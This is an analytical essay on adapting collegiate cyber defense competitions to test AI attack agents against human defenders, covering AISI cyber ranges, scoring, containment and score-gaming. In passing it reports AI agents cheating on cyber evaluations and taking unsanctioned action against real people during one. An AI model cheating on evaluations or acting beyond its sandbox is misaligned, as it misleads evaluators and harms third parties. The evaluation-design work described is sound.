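# Collegiate and attack-defense cyber competitions as templates for testing AI attackers against human defenders

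## What a hacking competition can lend to a test of AI attackers

A hacking competition is a timed contest on computer systems that the organisers have built to be attacked. In some competitions, each team works through a set of puzzles. In others, some people try to break into a network while others defend it. An AI attack agent is a language model with tools that chooses and carries out the steps of an attack itself. Researchers who want to know how dangerous these agents are have taken an interest in the live contests because most of their own tests use puzzles, or simulated networks that nobody is monitoring. A good result on those tests is evidence that the agent can find a way in, but very little evidence that it can keep its access once a defender notices it, patches the hole and tries to remove it.

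### A network that nobody defends

One of the better-known examples is "The Last Ones", a cyber range (a simulated network of machines, services and weaknesses) built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. A month later, the same model's success rate was 6 in 10, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached 3 in 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

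AISI acknowledged that the range had no active defenders or defensive tools and did not penalize the model for actions that would set off an alert. An agent could therefore noisily probe every machine on the range without consequence, though the same habit could get an attack stopped within minutes on a monitored network.

AISI has since made the network harder to attack, but has not added defenders. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a range with stronger security controls and no planted route to compromise. The two OpenAI models named in the title took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists some of the obstacles, including encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and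 endpoint protection, which is software on each machine that looks for suspicious behaviour. But the range had no security operations centre, the team that monitors a company's network, and neither people nor AI responded to incidents.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who said the results give no evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team. Haigh also thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. The two statements are consistent, since a company with poor security practices is unlikely to have a capable team on watch. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve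 hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's researchers on the remaining obstacle, which is that a real attacker would have to "avoid or outpace" whoever was monitoring and responding. Avoiding defenders takes stealth and outpacing them takes speed, and an undefended range tests neither skill very well.

Some researchers have filled the gap with software. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) runs the same scenario first with no defender and then with an AI agent defending, so that the drop in the attacker's success shows what the defender contributed. This is a good design that a trial with people could copy. But an AI defender is a poor stand-in for a person, because it can't show how long a tired analyst takes to believe an alert or whether a team will dare to unplug the mail server. *AgentCyberRange* (June 2026), a benchmark, found that the agents of that time triggered honeypots (decoys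 that exist only to catch intruders) and left warning signals under defensive pressure, but such signals hinder an attacker only if somebody acts on them.

### The first hour in three formats

Some hacking competitions have both human attackers and human defenders. The formats differ a good deal, and the quickest way to see how is to follow a team through its first hour.

Two of the formats are types of capture the flag (CTF) competition. A flag is a secret string that a team submits to prove that an attack or a solution worked. Shellphish and the ACTION Institute's *The 2026 iCTF Competition*, a briefing for a student contest, gives the example "ictf{all_work_and_no_play_makes_AI_a_dull_bot}".

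In a jeopardy CTF, each team gets a fixed board of puzzles. Team members divide up the puzzles and start with the easy ones. One might search a downloaded file for a flag while another tries to exploit a remote service to get one. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* describes a contest of this type in which about 150 human teams and a handful of AI teams had 48 hours to solve 20 tasks in cryptography and reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Nobody attacks the teams, and the puzzles don't get harder during the contest. AI agents can do very well in the first hour under these conditions. Anthropic reports that its model Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges within 60 minutes in a June 2025 contest for technology companies, then only two more over the next two days.

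An attack-defense CTF gives every team its own copy of the same flawed programs, which it must keep running while it breaks into the other teams' copies. Teams spend most of the first hour reading code. They make a backup and look for a flaw. When they find one, they need to patch it in their own copy, and they can also use it to attack any rival who has not patched it yet. The contest is scored in rounds called ticks, which typically last a few minutes. In each tick, the organisers' software plants new flags and runs a service check, an automated test of whether a program still works for a legitimate user. Teams therefore can't defend themselves by switching off a vulnerable program, and a working attack can earn points from new flags every tick until the victim fixes the flaw.

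The Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC), a US series of state, regional and national events, separates attack from defense. Up to eight students form a blue team, which defends a business network full of weaknesses. The attackers, or red team, are professional penetration testers, who are paid to break into systems with the owner's permission. A sensible blue team spends its first hour finding out what machines it has, changing passwords and looking for accounts that should not exist. It has to do this without breaking any services, because CCDC runs service checks too. It also has to complete injects, which are timed business tasks such as writing a policy or adding a new service, and these can arrive during an intrusion. Under NCCDC's *Rules and Requirements* (2025), the national rules for the 2026 season, officials disqualify any blue team that attacks a system outside its own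 network.

The collegiate format suits a trial in which an AI agent attacks and people defend, because it separates attackers from defenders. In attack-defense play, teams do both at once, so a poor attack score may only mean that a team assigned its best people to patching. However, a captured flag is much clearer proof of a successful attack than any of the points won or lost in the collegiate format.

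### What the organisers were trying to do

Anthropic entered Claude in seven competitions in 2025 and gave its reasons for using them as tests. The entrants, from high-school teams to professionals, provide a human baseline. The challenges are new, so the model cannot have seen the answers in training. Events are long enough to strain a model's memory but too short for its developers to improve it partway through an event. In the collegiate events, the opponent also adapts. Anthropic was thinking mostly of a model that solves puzzles or defends, but the reasons also apply to a model that attacks. Human defenders adapt too, and an attacking agent would have no published solution to use on a network built for the competition.

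The drawback is that a collegiate network is deliberately weak, so that students have something to repair. Zero Energy was hard to break into but nobody was watching it, while a CCDC network has eight people watching it but may be quite easy to break into. Even success on both would not show that an AI can break into a well-secured network while people are watching it.

The deeper difficulty is that competitions exist to rank teams and to teach students, and CCDC scoring is designed for both. A blue team gains points for working services and completed injects, loses points when the red team gets in, and can recover some of the loss by writing a thorough incident report that explains the intrusion and how to repair the damage. This is a sensible way to train future security analysts, but the national rules give the red team no score, and a blue team's total mixes the quality of the attack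 with the quality of the blue team's paperwork. The organisers can rank the students without measuring how good the attackers were, because they only need to know which teams did better than others.

### What a trial of an AI attacker has to deliver

To produce a meaningful result, a trial needs a way to measure the attacker, defenders of known standing, equal conditions, a human attacker for comparison, and containment.

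On The Last Ones, the attacker is measured by how many of 32 steps it completes. A defended network has no fixed sequence of steps, because the defenders may remove one before the agent reaches it. A more useful record would show when the agent got in, when somebody noticed, when the defenders got it out, and what it had reached by then. The trial's staff also have to protect that record from the agent. In July 2026 AISI announced that it had found cheating behaviour in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

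One run is not enough either, because a model that finishes a range in 3 attempts out of 10 will fail most single runs. The collegiate format helps because many blue teams defend at the same time, with nine in the 2025 Western regional. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of success against any one team. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that it fails against all nine is 0.7^9, or about 4%, so nine failures would be fairly strong evidence that its chance of success is below 30%. The outcomes would not be fully independent, since the same agent would attack every network in similar ways, but they would still be much better evidence than a single match.

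How much an agent proves by getting past the blue team depends on how skilled the defenders are. CCDC teams consist of full-time students, at most two of them graduate students, and their quality varies widely. If organisers know how each team has placed before, they can use that variation to estimate the agent's skill. An agent that beats the weaker half of the field but loses to last year's winners, for example, ranks roughly between them. But even the best CCDC team is a group of students defending an unfamiliar network, whereas Haigh's "capable security operations team" would know its own systems and would have had months to set up its alarms.

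Unequal conditions can shift a competition's result. In a jeopardy contest in March 2025, Anthropic's researcher started Claude 32 minutes late. Claude came 30th of 161 teams, and Anthropic estimated that it would have come 22nd had it started on time. In a collegiate qualifier a month earlier, the red team attacked Claude less aggressively than it attacked the humans, which makes Claude's placing hard to interpret. Test ranges can also create unintended advantages. On the Zero Energy range, a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, so they began further in than AISI had intended.

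Time is another condition, and possibly the most awkward one. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6. The Western regional gave its attackers 16 hours over two days. Under that limit, at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs would have counted as failures. An agent might compromise weaker collegiate networks faster, but watchful students might slow it down, and nobody can tell from the range results which effect would be larger. The organisers would have to fix the hours, computing budget and starting access in advance, and then hold the human attackers to the same hours and access.

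AI evaluations most often leave out those human attackers. AISI's 20 hours for The Last Ones is an estimate of how long a person would need on a network without defenders. If an agent attacks a blue team and the students evict it within the hour, the agent may be poor or the students may be excellent. Having a professional attack the same students from the same starting point would mostly resolve which it was. CCDC already has such professionals on site. The organisers would need to keep the professionals' attacks separate from the agent's, and from those of any AI-assisted red teamer, a human attacker who directs one or more agents and can overrule them. AISI did not measure how much its models could help a human attacker, and a trial that pools all three kinds of attack could not measure it either.

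Containment means that the agent attacks only the competition network. This used to be a formality, but in 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. After a run of such incidents, the NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, called for strong safeguards and real-time oversight, and warned that detection after the fact would not be enough. That demand is harder to meet at a student competition than in a laboratory, because volunteers and students are on the network, some of them will type real passwords into it, and the defenders normally use the open internet to look up instructions. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off. Doing the same at a competition would take away one of the students' ordinary tools, but leaving the internet on would require a connection that the students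 can use and the agent cannot, even after the agent has taken over a student's machine.

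## The National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition: networks, services and business tasks

The Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition began with a 2004 workshop in San Antonio, Texas, where academics and students discussed setting up a national contest. CISSE's *The National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition* recounts that several of the Texans agreed to start with a regional one. The Center for Infrastructure Assurance and Security (CIAS) at the University of Texas at San Antonio hosted it in spring 2005, with five schools taking part. By 2019 the series had grown to 241 schools. According to National CCDC's published history, the founders wanted to keep colleges from gaining an edge through better hardware or faster connections. The organisers now give every team a copy of the same ready-made company network, which the students take over and defend.

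The series has nine regions, and each season runs from winter to spring. In the Southwest, SWCCDC planned a qualifier for February 2026, with the top eight teams advancing to a regional in March and the regional winner to the national final in April. The Northeast held a four-and-a-half-hour qualifier in January and a regional of about eleven hours over two days in March. NECCDL's *2026 Season Regional Blue Team Packet* (2026) explains that the regional winner goes to the final and the runner-up to a wildcard round for the final's tenth place. The 2026 final lasted 16 hours over two days. Ten student teams defended from sites across the country, and The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) reports that an eleventh team consisted entirely of AI agents.

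The organisers of a trial could therefore choose how strong the defenders are. Magill, a recent captain of the University of Central Florida (UCF) team, writes in the personal account *CCDC* that the Southeast qualifier has more than 40 teams. An AI agent attacking there would meet many defenders of mixed ability, while in the final it would meet only ten student teams, but much better ones. However, a qualifier as short as the Northeast's might end before an agent as slow as the ones on the Zero Energy range had made much progress.

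### Entering a team

In the 2026 Northeast competition, a college can register up to twelve students and choose eight of them to compete. The national NCCDC rules require those eight to finish the event they started, barring extreme circumstances, but NECCDL, the league that runs the Northeast region, lets a team field a different eight on the second day of the regional. A trial of AI attackers would do better with the national rule. Otherwise, an agent might struggle on the second day simply because it faces fresh defenders.

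The college's coach can train the students but can't advise them once the event starts, even overnight. Nobody else outside the team can help them either. The students also can't attack outside systems, including the red team's, so an AI attacker would never have to defend its own machines.

Students can use programs they wrote themselves if they published them on a site such as GitHub at least three months earlier. They also have to declare the programs to officials, agree to share the links with the other teams, and stop changing the code after a deadline. Anything they use on the internet has to be free and available to every team. They can't bring laptops, phones or flash drives without permission, though printed notes are fine.

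NCCDC's rules on tools and internet use do not mention AI, but they still prohibit some uses of it. Team-written tools may not use cloud services or cloud processing outside the competition, so a program may not send the team's logs to a hosted language model. This excludes most AI agents that students might build, because the strongest models run on their developers' servers. Paid chatbot subscriptions are also prohibited because they are not free.

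It is less clear whether the rules allow a free chatbot. It seems to be a public resource, since any team could open one. But the rules also forbid private communication with non-team members that would give an unfair advantage, and a chatbot might count as a non-team member. A model that runs entirely on the competition's own machines might be allowed if it is free to download and the team published any code of its own in time, but it would probably be much weaker than a hosted model.

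In practice, the organisers did not treat the rules as a ban on AI. Magill writes that students at the 2026 final could use AI only as a chatbot, while the red team could use whatever it liked. The Northeast's July 2026 amendments to the national rules don't mention AI either, and searches found no 2027 edition of the national rules. A trial would need an explicit rule on AI, because a chatbot changes what a team of eight students can do.

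AI can also help students before the event. UCF used it to speed up work on Red Baron, a tool of about 30,000 lines of code that watches machines for signs of intrusion. According to Magill, red teams at both the regional and the national event prepared ways to break Red Baron and looked for it on the networks to identify UCF's team. The three-month rule makes such preparation easier, since attackers and rival teams can both read the published code. An AI agent could read every team's tools before the event, which few human attackers would have the patience to do. A trial that compares AI and human attackers should give both the same access to the students' code.

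### Taking over the network

In the 2026 Northeast scenario, the students have just joined ChefOps, a company that runs computer systems for restaurants. Its first client is a regional chain with outdated equipment. NECCDL's *2026 Season Qualifier Blue Team Packet* (2026) lists 21 technologies the students might find there, nine of them confirmed, and gives the schedule. At 10:00 the organisers hand out the passwords, open the network and start scoring.

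Teams sometimes see part of the network in advance. A week before the qualifier, they could spend two hours on part of it in an optional test session. NECCDL lets teams keep the scans and screenshots they make in such a session, but doesn't let them copy files from the machines.

National CyberWatch Center's *2025 Mid-Atlantic Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition Qualifier Team Packet* (2025) gives a fuller description of the qualifier's network, which has ten virtual machines: seven servers, two workstations and a firewall that connects three zones. The table leaves out the second workstation.

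| Zone | System | Main job |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Windows Server 2019 | Docker containers, remote access |
| Internal | Debian 10 | Domain names (DNS), clock time |
| User | Ubuntu 18 | Web server |
| User | Windows Server 2019 | Active Directory (user accounts), DNS, network addresses |
| User | Ubuntu | Workstation |
| Public | Splunk 9.1.1 | Collecting and searching logs |
| Public | CentOS 7 | Online shop |
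| Public | Fedora 21 | Webmail, web applications |
| Between zones | Palo Alto firewall 11.0.0 | Controlling traffic |

The webmail server ran Fedora 21, a 2014 release. Fedora's developers stopped issuing security fixes for it in 2015, so the server had gone about nine years without them. The firewall's password was "Changeme123". Default passwords are fairly common in these events. In CSSIA's *2014 Invitational CCDC Team Pack* (2014), the guide to a practice event, nearly every machine has the password "changeme". Both packets warn teams not to assume that any system works properly or is secure.

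The students have to keep five kinds of service running. The scoring software checks the two web services by requesting a page and comparing it with the expected content. It also sends and receives email, looks up domain names, and logs in to mailboxes with usernames from Active Directory. The services depend on one another, so a hasty repair to the user accounts could easily bring down email. Teams can move a service to another server, but its public address has to stay the same.

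Competition machines reach the internet through a proxy that allows only approved sites, including the teams' code repositories. The students control those machines through a browser on their own computers, which have an ordinary internet connection. This partly solves the containment problem, because the competition network could be taken offline and students could still look up instructions on their own computers. An agent that took over a competition machine would then gain no internet access from it. The organisers would still have to supply software updates from a local store and stop the agent from reaching the students' computers.

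The packet is a problem for a trial because it is public and gives the network's layout, software versions and first firewall password. A model may have seen it in training or could find it with a search. A note that the organisers have updated Splunk suggests that they reuse the layout. To preserve the novelty that Anthropic valued in competitions, they would have to build a new network and keep its description offline until the trial ended.

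### The value and cost of an inherited network

Giving every team the same network is very useful for an experiment. If an agent takes over six of ten networks, the four failures can't be due to some teams inheriting a better firewall. They must come from what the defenders did, or from luck and variation in the agent's choices. Because the machines are virtual, organisers can also make more copies and have a human professional attack comparable teams from the same starting point.

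The networks are identical only at the start. After two hours, one team may have repaired the webmail server while another has not looked at it, so an attack launched then will be against ten different networks. This is fine if the trial is meant to include the quality of the repairs, but the agent should start attacking every network at the same time, or the effects of timing will be mistaken for differences in skill.

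The starting state also has to include any access the attackers already have. Magill writes that the Southeast region lets its red team plant access before the students start. He says the red team at the 2026 final also received access to the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, which students had not expected. His own team lost access to everything on the second day, so he has reason to resent this. Researchers would learn little about how well an agent breaks in if it started with that kind of access.

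Nobody has tuned the network's defenses either, so the students have to decide during the competition which alerts matter and who should see them. If they detect the agent, it is mostly through their own work, and a trial can measure what eight people achieve from a known starting point.

Because the network is deliberately weak, the first break-in shouldn't count for much in a trial. An agent that gets into the outdated webmail server may only have run a published exploit, which a beginner could do. What happens after the students have patched the hole and removed the agent is more informative, because by then they have closed at least some of the easy routes.

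The network is also unfamiliar to the people defending it. In Dakota State University's *DSU wins National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition title* (2026), Kalen McNab, a member of the winning team, says that the competition rewards watching for strange traffic "that you have not seen before". Students need to know what normal traffic looks like to do this, and in the first hour they have seen hardly any of it. The Mid-Atlantic organisers can make the task harder with software that generates both ordinary and suspicious-looking traffic. Magill thinks even well-prepared teams can't fully understand these networks in 24 to 48 hours.

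This probably favours an AI attacker in particular. At the start, attackers and defenders are both learning the network, and software that can examine ten machines at once may well learn it faster than eight people. In a company, the defenders would know the network long before the attack. Teams make up some of the gap through practice. In UT San Antonio's *Students from the College of AI, Cyber and Computing identify strengths* (2026), captain Derya Yavuz Ionescu says everyone on her team has a list of things to do as soon as they reach a keyboard. A longer preview than the Northeast's two hours would help more, and every team could still have the same network.

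### Injects and the working day

The students also run a company, which involves completing business tasks called injects. In the Northeast competition, an inject may be a message from a supervisor, a work order for a project, or a ticket about something broken. The request does not always specify what the team should deliver, so the students may have to interpret it or ask. Each inject has its own deadline, and late work earns no points. Injects make up half of the available points, but the organisers do not disclose how many each one carries.

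Volunteers on the orange team play staff, clients, executives and law enforcement agents. The organisers also check at random whether a particular employee can still log in to a particular system, and deduct points if not. A student who locks a suspicious account may therefore be shutting out an intruder or a legitimate employee. If the lockout was a proper response to an attack, the team can recover the points by explaining it in an incident report, provided the red team confirms the attack.

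This work takes students away from security. If two are writing a policy and a third is dealing with a customer, five are left to look after ten machines. Ionescu recalls that one of the hardest stretches of the 2026 final came when her team's main identity systems went offline and the students had to rebuild them from scratch while business requests kept arriving. Mistakes on injects can also harm a team's services, as happened to Magill's team with some technical injects at the 2024 final. Adding a new service for an inject may also give the attacker a new way in.

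Injects force students to make the kind of choices employees face, such as whether to spend half an hour on an odd login when a report is due in forty minutes. The longer they put off investigating the login, the more an attacker benefits. Without injects, eight students who knew an attack was coming could watch the logs all day and switch off everything that the scoring software did not test. Very few IT departments can work like that, because their employers pay them to keep the business going.

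Since every team gets the same injects at the same time, a trial could also give half the teams twice as many, to test whether a heavier workload makes them slower to notice the agent. With only ten teams, the result would be suggestive at best, but a qualifier with 40 teams might give a usable answer.

Injects don't make students behave like employees in every respect, though. An ordinary employee has no reason to expect an attack today, and most odd logins turn out to be harmless. Competitors know that professionals are attacking them, and they can be too suspicious. NECCDL has to remind teams to consider whether they caused a problem themselves before blaming the red team. A trial with students would therefore tend to overestimate how alert a company's staff are. Students' unfamiliarity with the network would also tend to make them look worse than those staff, and there is no reason to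 expect the two errors to cancel out.

### Reporting and recovering from an intrusion

When the students find an intruder, they can write an incident report. NCCDC's rules require the addresses involved, a timeline, the passwords and access the attacker obtained, the damage, and a plan for repairing it. Vague or incomplete reports earn no credit. Researchers could compare these timelines with the AI attacker's logs to see how long each intrusion went unnoticed. A report's submission time is a less reliable guide, because a busy team may write up an intrusion hours after noticing it.

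A team that can't repair a server can ask the black team, the officials who build and run the network, to restore it. In the Northeast regional, the team loses points for this, and the penalty grows with repeated requests. Restoring the server removes the attacker's persistence on it, meaning any access set up to outlast the original way in. But it also brings back the server's original flaws and default passwords, so an agent that still has a foothold elsewhere on the network could break in again the same way. A trial should record restorations separately, because a team that requests one has not shown that it can find the intruder.

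The Mid-Atlantic qualifier also bars participants from publishing assessments of the competition or of any team's performance. Researchers would need to change this rule, because a paper about a trial would consist largely of such assessments.

### Networks that students build themselves

In Iowa State University's cyber defense competitions, students prepare the network before anybody attacks it. Under ISEAGE's *Competition Rules*, teams of up to eight get remote access at any hour during a setup period. They have to secure the services that the organisers provide and set up the rest to fit a written scenario. They can ask anyone for help, including the officials, until the attack phase begins, typically at 8 a.m. on competition day. From then on, the teams also deal with "anomalies", Iowa State's version of injects.

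These defenders are closer to a company's own staff. They know which machines they have and why, and they have had time to decide what to monitor, so they should notice an unfamiliar login. An agent that got past them would have beaten planned defenses.

But it would be harder to compare one team with another. If an agent broke into six networks out of ten, those six might have been badly built, whatever the students did during the attack. The outside help makes this worse, because a network that a professional mentor helped to secure might withstand an attack even if none of the students noticed it. CCDC's shared network is better for comparing attackers, while Iowa State's format gives a better idea of how an attacker would fare against people who had time to prepare.

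Some of Iowa State's other rules would distort a trial. Students can't change a required user's password without permission. Even after an attacker has stolen it, they have to show the officials evidence and ask for a change, so an agent may keep its access longer than it would in a company with a quick help desk. Students also can't block particular internet addresses by hand, a practice the organisers consider unrealistic. This rule protects an attacker who uses only a few addresses, as an agent in a contained test probably would.

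Iowa State requires each team to submit a document before the attack phase describing its network and how it plans to secure it. This would be worth adopting in CCDC, even though students there inherit their network. They could write a shorter version after their first hour, listing what they had changed and what they were monitoring, if the agent waited until they had finished. Researchers could then tell whether the agent had bypassed a working defense or used a hole that the team had not yet closed.

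## Scoring in the Northeast regional and Iowa State competitions

The Northeast regional gives each team a single score for two days of competition. Half of the attainable points are for injects and half for keeping services running. Officials then subtract points for successful red team attacks, up to half of the attainable total. If 10,000 points are attainable, a team can earn up to 5,000 for injects and 5,000 for services, and can lose up to 5,000 to the red team.

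Teams earn service points each time a service passes a check. NECCDL gives more points for services that matter more to the business and none for a failed check, and it may also penalize a team that disconnects a service. According to National CyberWatch Center's *Preparing for the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC)*, a team at the 2012 national final lost 50 points when a service failed six checks in a row, and another 50 for each further run of six. The guide quotes a 2013 blog post by a red team member, who wrote that keeping services down was "an important Red Team strategy" because the penalty kept growing. Scoring rules can therefore also change what the attackers do. An AI agent told to make the students lose as many points as possible might spend its time taking down a mail server, and researchers would learn little about whether it could quietly steal data.

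People mark the injects, and their marking is strict. NECCDL's *Regionals Debrief* (2026) lists the average mark for each inject at the March event. Excluding the exit survey, the 13 averages range from 9% to 55%, with a mean of 38%. Officials may also mark an inject by ranking the teams against one another, so a team's inject points can depend on which other teams entered.

### Winning points back

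In the Northeast regional, a team can win back the points it lost to an attack by filing an accurate incident report, but a very poor report can increase the deduction. A team that notices an odd login but can't explain it may therefore decide not to report it, so researchers couldn't treat a missing report as proof that nobody noticed the attack.

The quality of a team's written report also affects its score. NECCDL's *Red Team Advice* tells students to write the executive summary in terms their grandparents would understand, and warns them not to report the organisers' own service checker as an attack. Two teams can therefore lose very different numbers of points to the same attack. Suppose an agent breaks into two networks in the same way and each team loses 1,000 points. If one team explains the intrusion clearly and recovers all its points, while the other submits a page of jargon and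 recovers none, the final deductions are 0 and 1,000 even though the agent did equally well against both.

Whoever marks the reports also needs to know what the attackers did. At Iowa State, ISEAGE has its red team keep detailed accounts of every attack, which the students can read afterwards. For an AI attacker, a log of its commands could replace these accounts, as long as the officials recorded it themselves and didn't rely on the agent's own summary.

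A trial could improve the measure by using the deduction before any credit for reports, but the total would still depend on how many points officials assigned to each kind of break-in. At the 2012 Mid-Atlantic regional, as National CyberWatch Center describes it, a team lost 25 points if the red team got into an ordinary user's account on one of its systems, 100 for administrator access, and 200 for the theft of customers' names, addresses and card numbers. A loss of 200 points could therefore mean one stolen customer database or eight ordinary accounts. The officials also deducted points only once for the same method on the same system. If an attacker lost access and got back in the same way, the team lost no more points, so the deduction would miss some of the repeated break-ins that matter most in a trial.

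### Iowa State's weights

Iowa State divides the points among more categories. ISEAGE's *Competition Scoring Guide* gives 20% to automated service scans, which run every five minutes, and another 20% to usability, which volunteers judge by trying to use the services. The table compares these weights with the Northeast's and with those in CyberForce Competition's *Overview, Rules, & Scoring* (2025), which covers a student event run by the US Department of Energy.

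| What earns or loses points | Northeast, 2026 | Iowa State | CyberForce, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated service checks | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Business tasks | 50% | 15% | 15% |
| Checks by human users | Small deductions | 20% | 15% |
| Documents and presentations | Within business tasks | 10% | 25% |
| Red team results | Deduction of up to 50% | 30% | 25% |
| Intrusion reports | Reduce the deduction | 5% | Within red team results |

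Iowa State's 30% for red team results has two parts, of which flags make up 20%. A flag is a file that the red team has to copy from a server or plant on one. A team starts with full marks and loses 100 points for each flag the red team copies or plants. It can win back up to 50 points per flag by explaining how the attackers did it and how it will stop them next time.

The other 10% comes from the red team's opinion of the defenders. The attackers award up to 100 points for sensible security measures, up to 100 for rational responses, and up to 50 for "spirit", which includes conduct and physical security. An agent couldn't easily make these judgements, and a trial wouldn't need them to measure how far the agent got.

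The flag count would be more useful. If the red team can't find a flag, though, the officials treat it as captured unless the students can prove it was there. Researchers would have to remove these cases, or an agent could get credit for a file that a student forgot to install.

Capturing every flag in Iowa State's competition would take away at most 20% of a team's score, so it might not change the ranking very much. A red team in the Northeast can take away up to 50%. Iowa State's flag count is better evidence about the attacker than the Northeast's deduction, but it has less influence on who wins.

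Organisers have no objective way to weigh an hour of working email against a stolen database, so they set the weights by judgement and change them over time. In the Department of Energy's *Blue Team Rules and Scoring* (2018), the red team's results and service uptime each carried 30%. By 2025 these weights had fallen to 25% and 20%, respectively. *Design and Implementation of an Availability Scoring System for Cyber Defence Exercises* (Pihelgas, 2020) describes a much larger exercise, in which each of 22 teams was responsible for 140 machines in 2018. Availability made up about a third of the positive points, roughly as much as a team could lose to attacks.

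### A worked score

Consider three invented teams under the Northeast's scheme, with 10,000 points attainable.

| Team | Services | Injects | Lost to the red team | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,500 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 5,500 |
| B | 3,000 | 4,000 | 500 | 6,500 |
| C | 4,800 | 4,700 | 3,000 | 6,500 |

The ranking is not a reliable measure of how well each team kept the attackers out. Team B beats Team A by 1,000 points and also lost less to the red team, but Team C ties with Team B after losing six times as much. Team C kept its services up and did its paperwork well while the red team went through its network, which could happen if the attackers copied files and broke nothing.

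The ranking can also change while the attack stays the same. If Team A had matched Team C on injects, it would have finished on 7,200 points and beaten both other teams, while still losing 2,000 points to the red team. With the same performances and deductions, Team A would also have beaten Team B, by 6,250 to 6,000, if the organisers had given services three-quarters of the points and injects one quarter.

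Looking only at the deductions doesn't fully solve the problem. Team B's 500-point deduction might be all that the red team took, or it might be what remained of 2,500 points after excellent incident reports. Team B also missed 2,000 service points, and the score would be the same whether the red team shut down its mail server or a student wrote a bad firewall rule.

The invented teams do rather well on injects compared with teams at the real regional, where the average mark was 38%. But something similar seems to have happened at the 2026 national final. *Swarnam at NCCDC Nationals* (Qweary, 2026) gives an attacker's account of a team that had fewer than 1,000 service points, while its attackers had more than 2,500 points in accepted reports. The team still placed sixth of the ten student teams. Qweary thought the attackers' result was about average for the red team that weekend, which nobody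 could have inferred from the team's placing alone.

### Passing the check without serving anyone

Students know how the scoring works, and some exploit it. A catalogue published by tirefire lists 18 CCDC shortcuts and what organisers can do about each. It attributes the shortcuts to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people treat it as a target.

Several of the shortcuts make a broken service appear to work. A team can replace its mail server with a small program that accepts messages and delivers none of them. It can copy every page of an online shop and serve the copies, so that the scoring software finds the text it checks for while customers can't log in or buy anything. It can also work out when the checks come and run the service only around those times. All of these give an attacker less to attack. A copied page has no database behind it, so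 an agent might fail to break into the shop only because the team had replaced it with copies.

Another shortcut is to identify the scoring software by its address, browser label or timing, give it a proper answer and block all other visitors. ccdc-cyberdefense.pages.dev, an anonymous site with advice for teams, recommends putting the scoring engine's addresses on an approved list. Students have a reason to do this, since the national rules hold them responsible if their firewall blocks a check. Iowa State forbids any preferential treatment of its scanner and can take back points earned this way.

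Recognizable attack traffic would be particularly damaging in a trial. If all of an agent's traffic came from one address, or had an unusually regular rhythm, students could learn to block the agent without finding out how it got in. They might appear to defend very well but be unable to stop the same agent from a different address.

Students can also restore a machine to an earlier saved state, which undoes an intrusion without investigating it. Tirefire describes teams that do this automatically every hour. At the 2026 Northeast regional, somebody overheard a student say, "Someone's in our machines, I'm going to do another nuke."

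The Northeast regional discourages repeated restorations by raising the number of points they require. Each team has 1,000 points to spend on help from the officials. The first two restorations require 30 points each, and each later one requires as many as the previous two combined, so the third requires 60 and the seventh 390. Seven restorations would use 990 points. CyberForce lets teams return to their own saved copies, but only twice per machine per hour, so teams could still reset a machine every hour.

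### Points per minute

Teams can also exploit the scoring without faking anything, by prioritizing the tasks that most improve their score. The same anonymous site's *CCDC Championship Preparation Guide* tells teams to put services first, because they can never recover points lost to downtime but can reduce a red team penalty later.

Suppose a student has 40 minutes, enough time for only one of two tasks. The first is an inject worth 300 points. At the Northeast's average mark, it would earn about 114 points, or nearly 3 points a minute. The second is investigating an odd login that has an even chance of being an attack. If it is an attack, a good report could recover 100 points, so the expected gain is 50 points, or a little over 1 point a minute. A team trying to maximize its score will complete the inject and leave the login uninvestigated.

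The Northeast regional keeps its inject values secret, which makes it harder for students to weigh tasks by points, but they can guess that a long technical task is worth more than a short one. In a trial, how long an attacking agent went undisturbed would partly reflect these guesses. Employees also put off security work, but not because an investigation earns a third as many points as a policy document.

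Teams can also take shortcuts on injects by submitting a policy from a template site or having a chatbot write one. Tirefire recommends asking for details that students would know only if they had looked at the network, or asking them to apply a policy and show evidence that they did. It also says that detecting AI-written text is unreliable. Specific questions would probably catch a lazy team, though students could paste their network's details into the chatbot.

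### What the organisers do about it

The easiest remedy is a better automated check. The scoring software can log in, submit a form and look for the result, a test that a page of copied text would fail. Organisers can also vary the timing and give the checks and the red team addresses from the same range, so that students can't block one without risking blocking the other. Tirefire recommends sharing addresses over punishing teams afterwards, because it stops address-based tricks altogether. But sharing addresses takes more equipment and coordination, and complicated checks are more likely to fail when nothing is wrong. It also hides only the address, so students might still recognise an agent that behaves unlike a person.

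Volunteers acting as customers catch more than automated checks do. They can notice that an order never arrived or that yesterday's email has disappeared, and Iowa State officials can mark a service as down by hand. But this takes many people, and they can't watch every service all the time. Iowa State's volunteers make between two and four full checks during a competition, so a fake service might survive for hours. In the Northeast, a team loses only 5 points for a failed employee login check, so it risks little by running a fake service that otherwise keeps passing.

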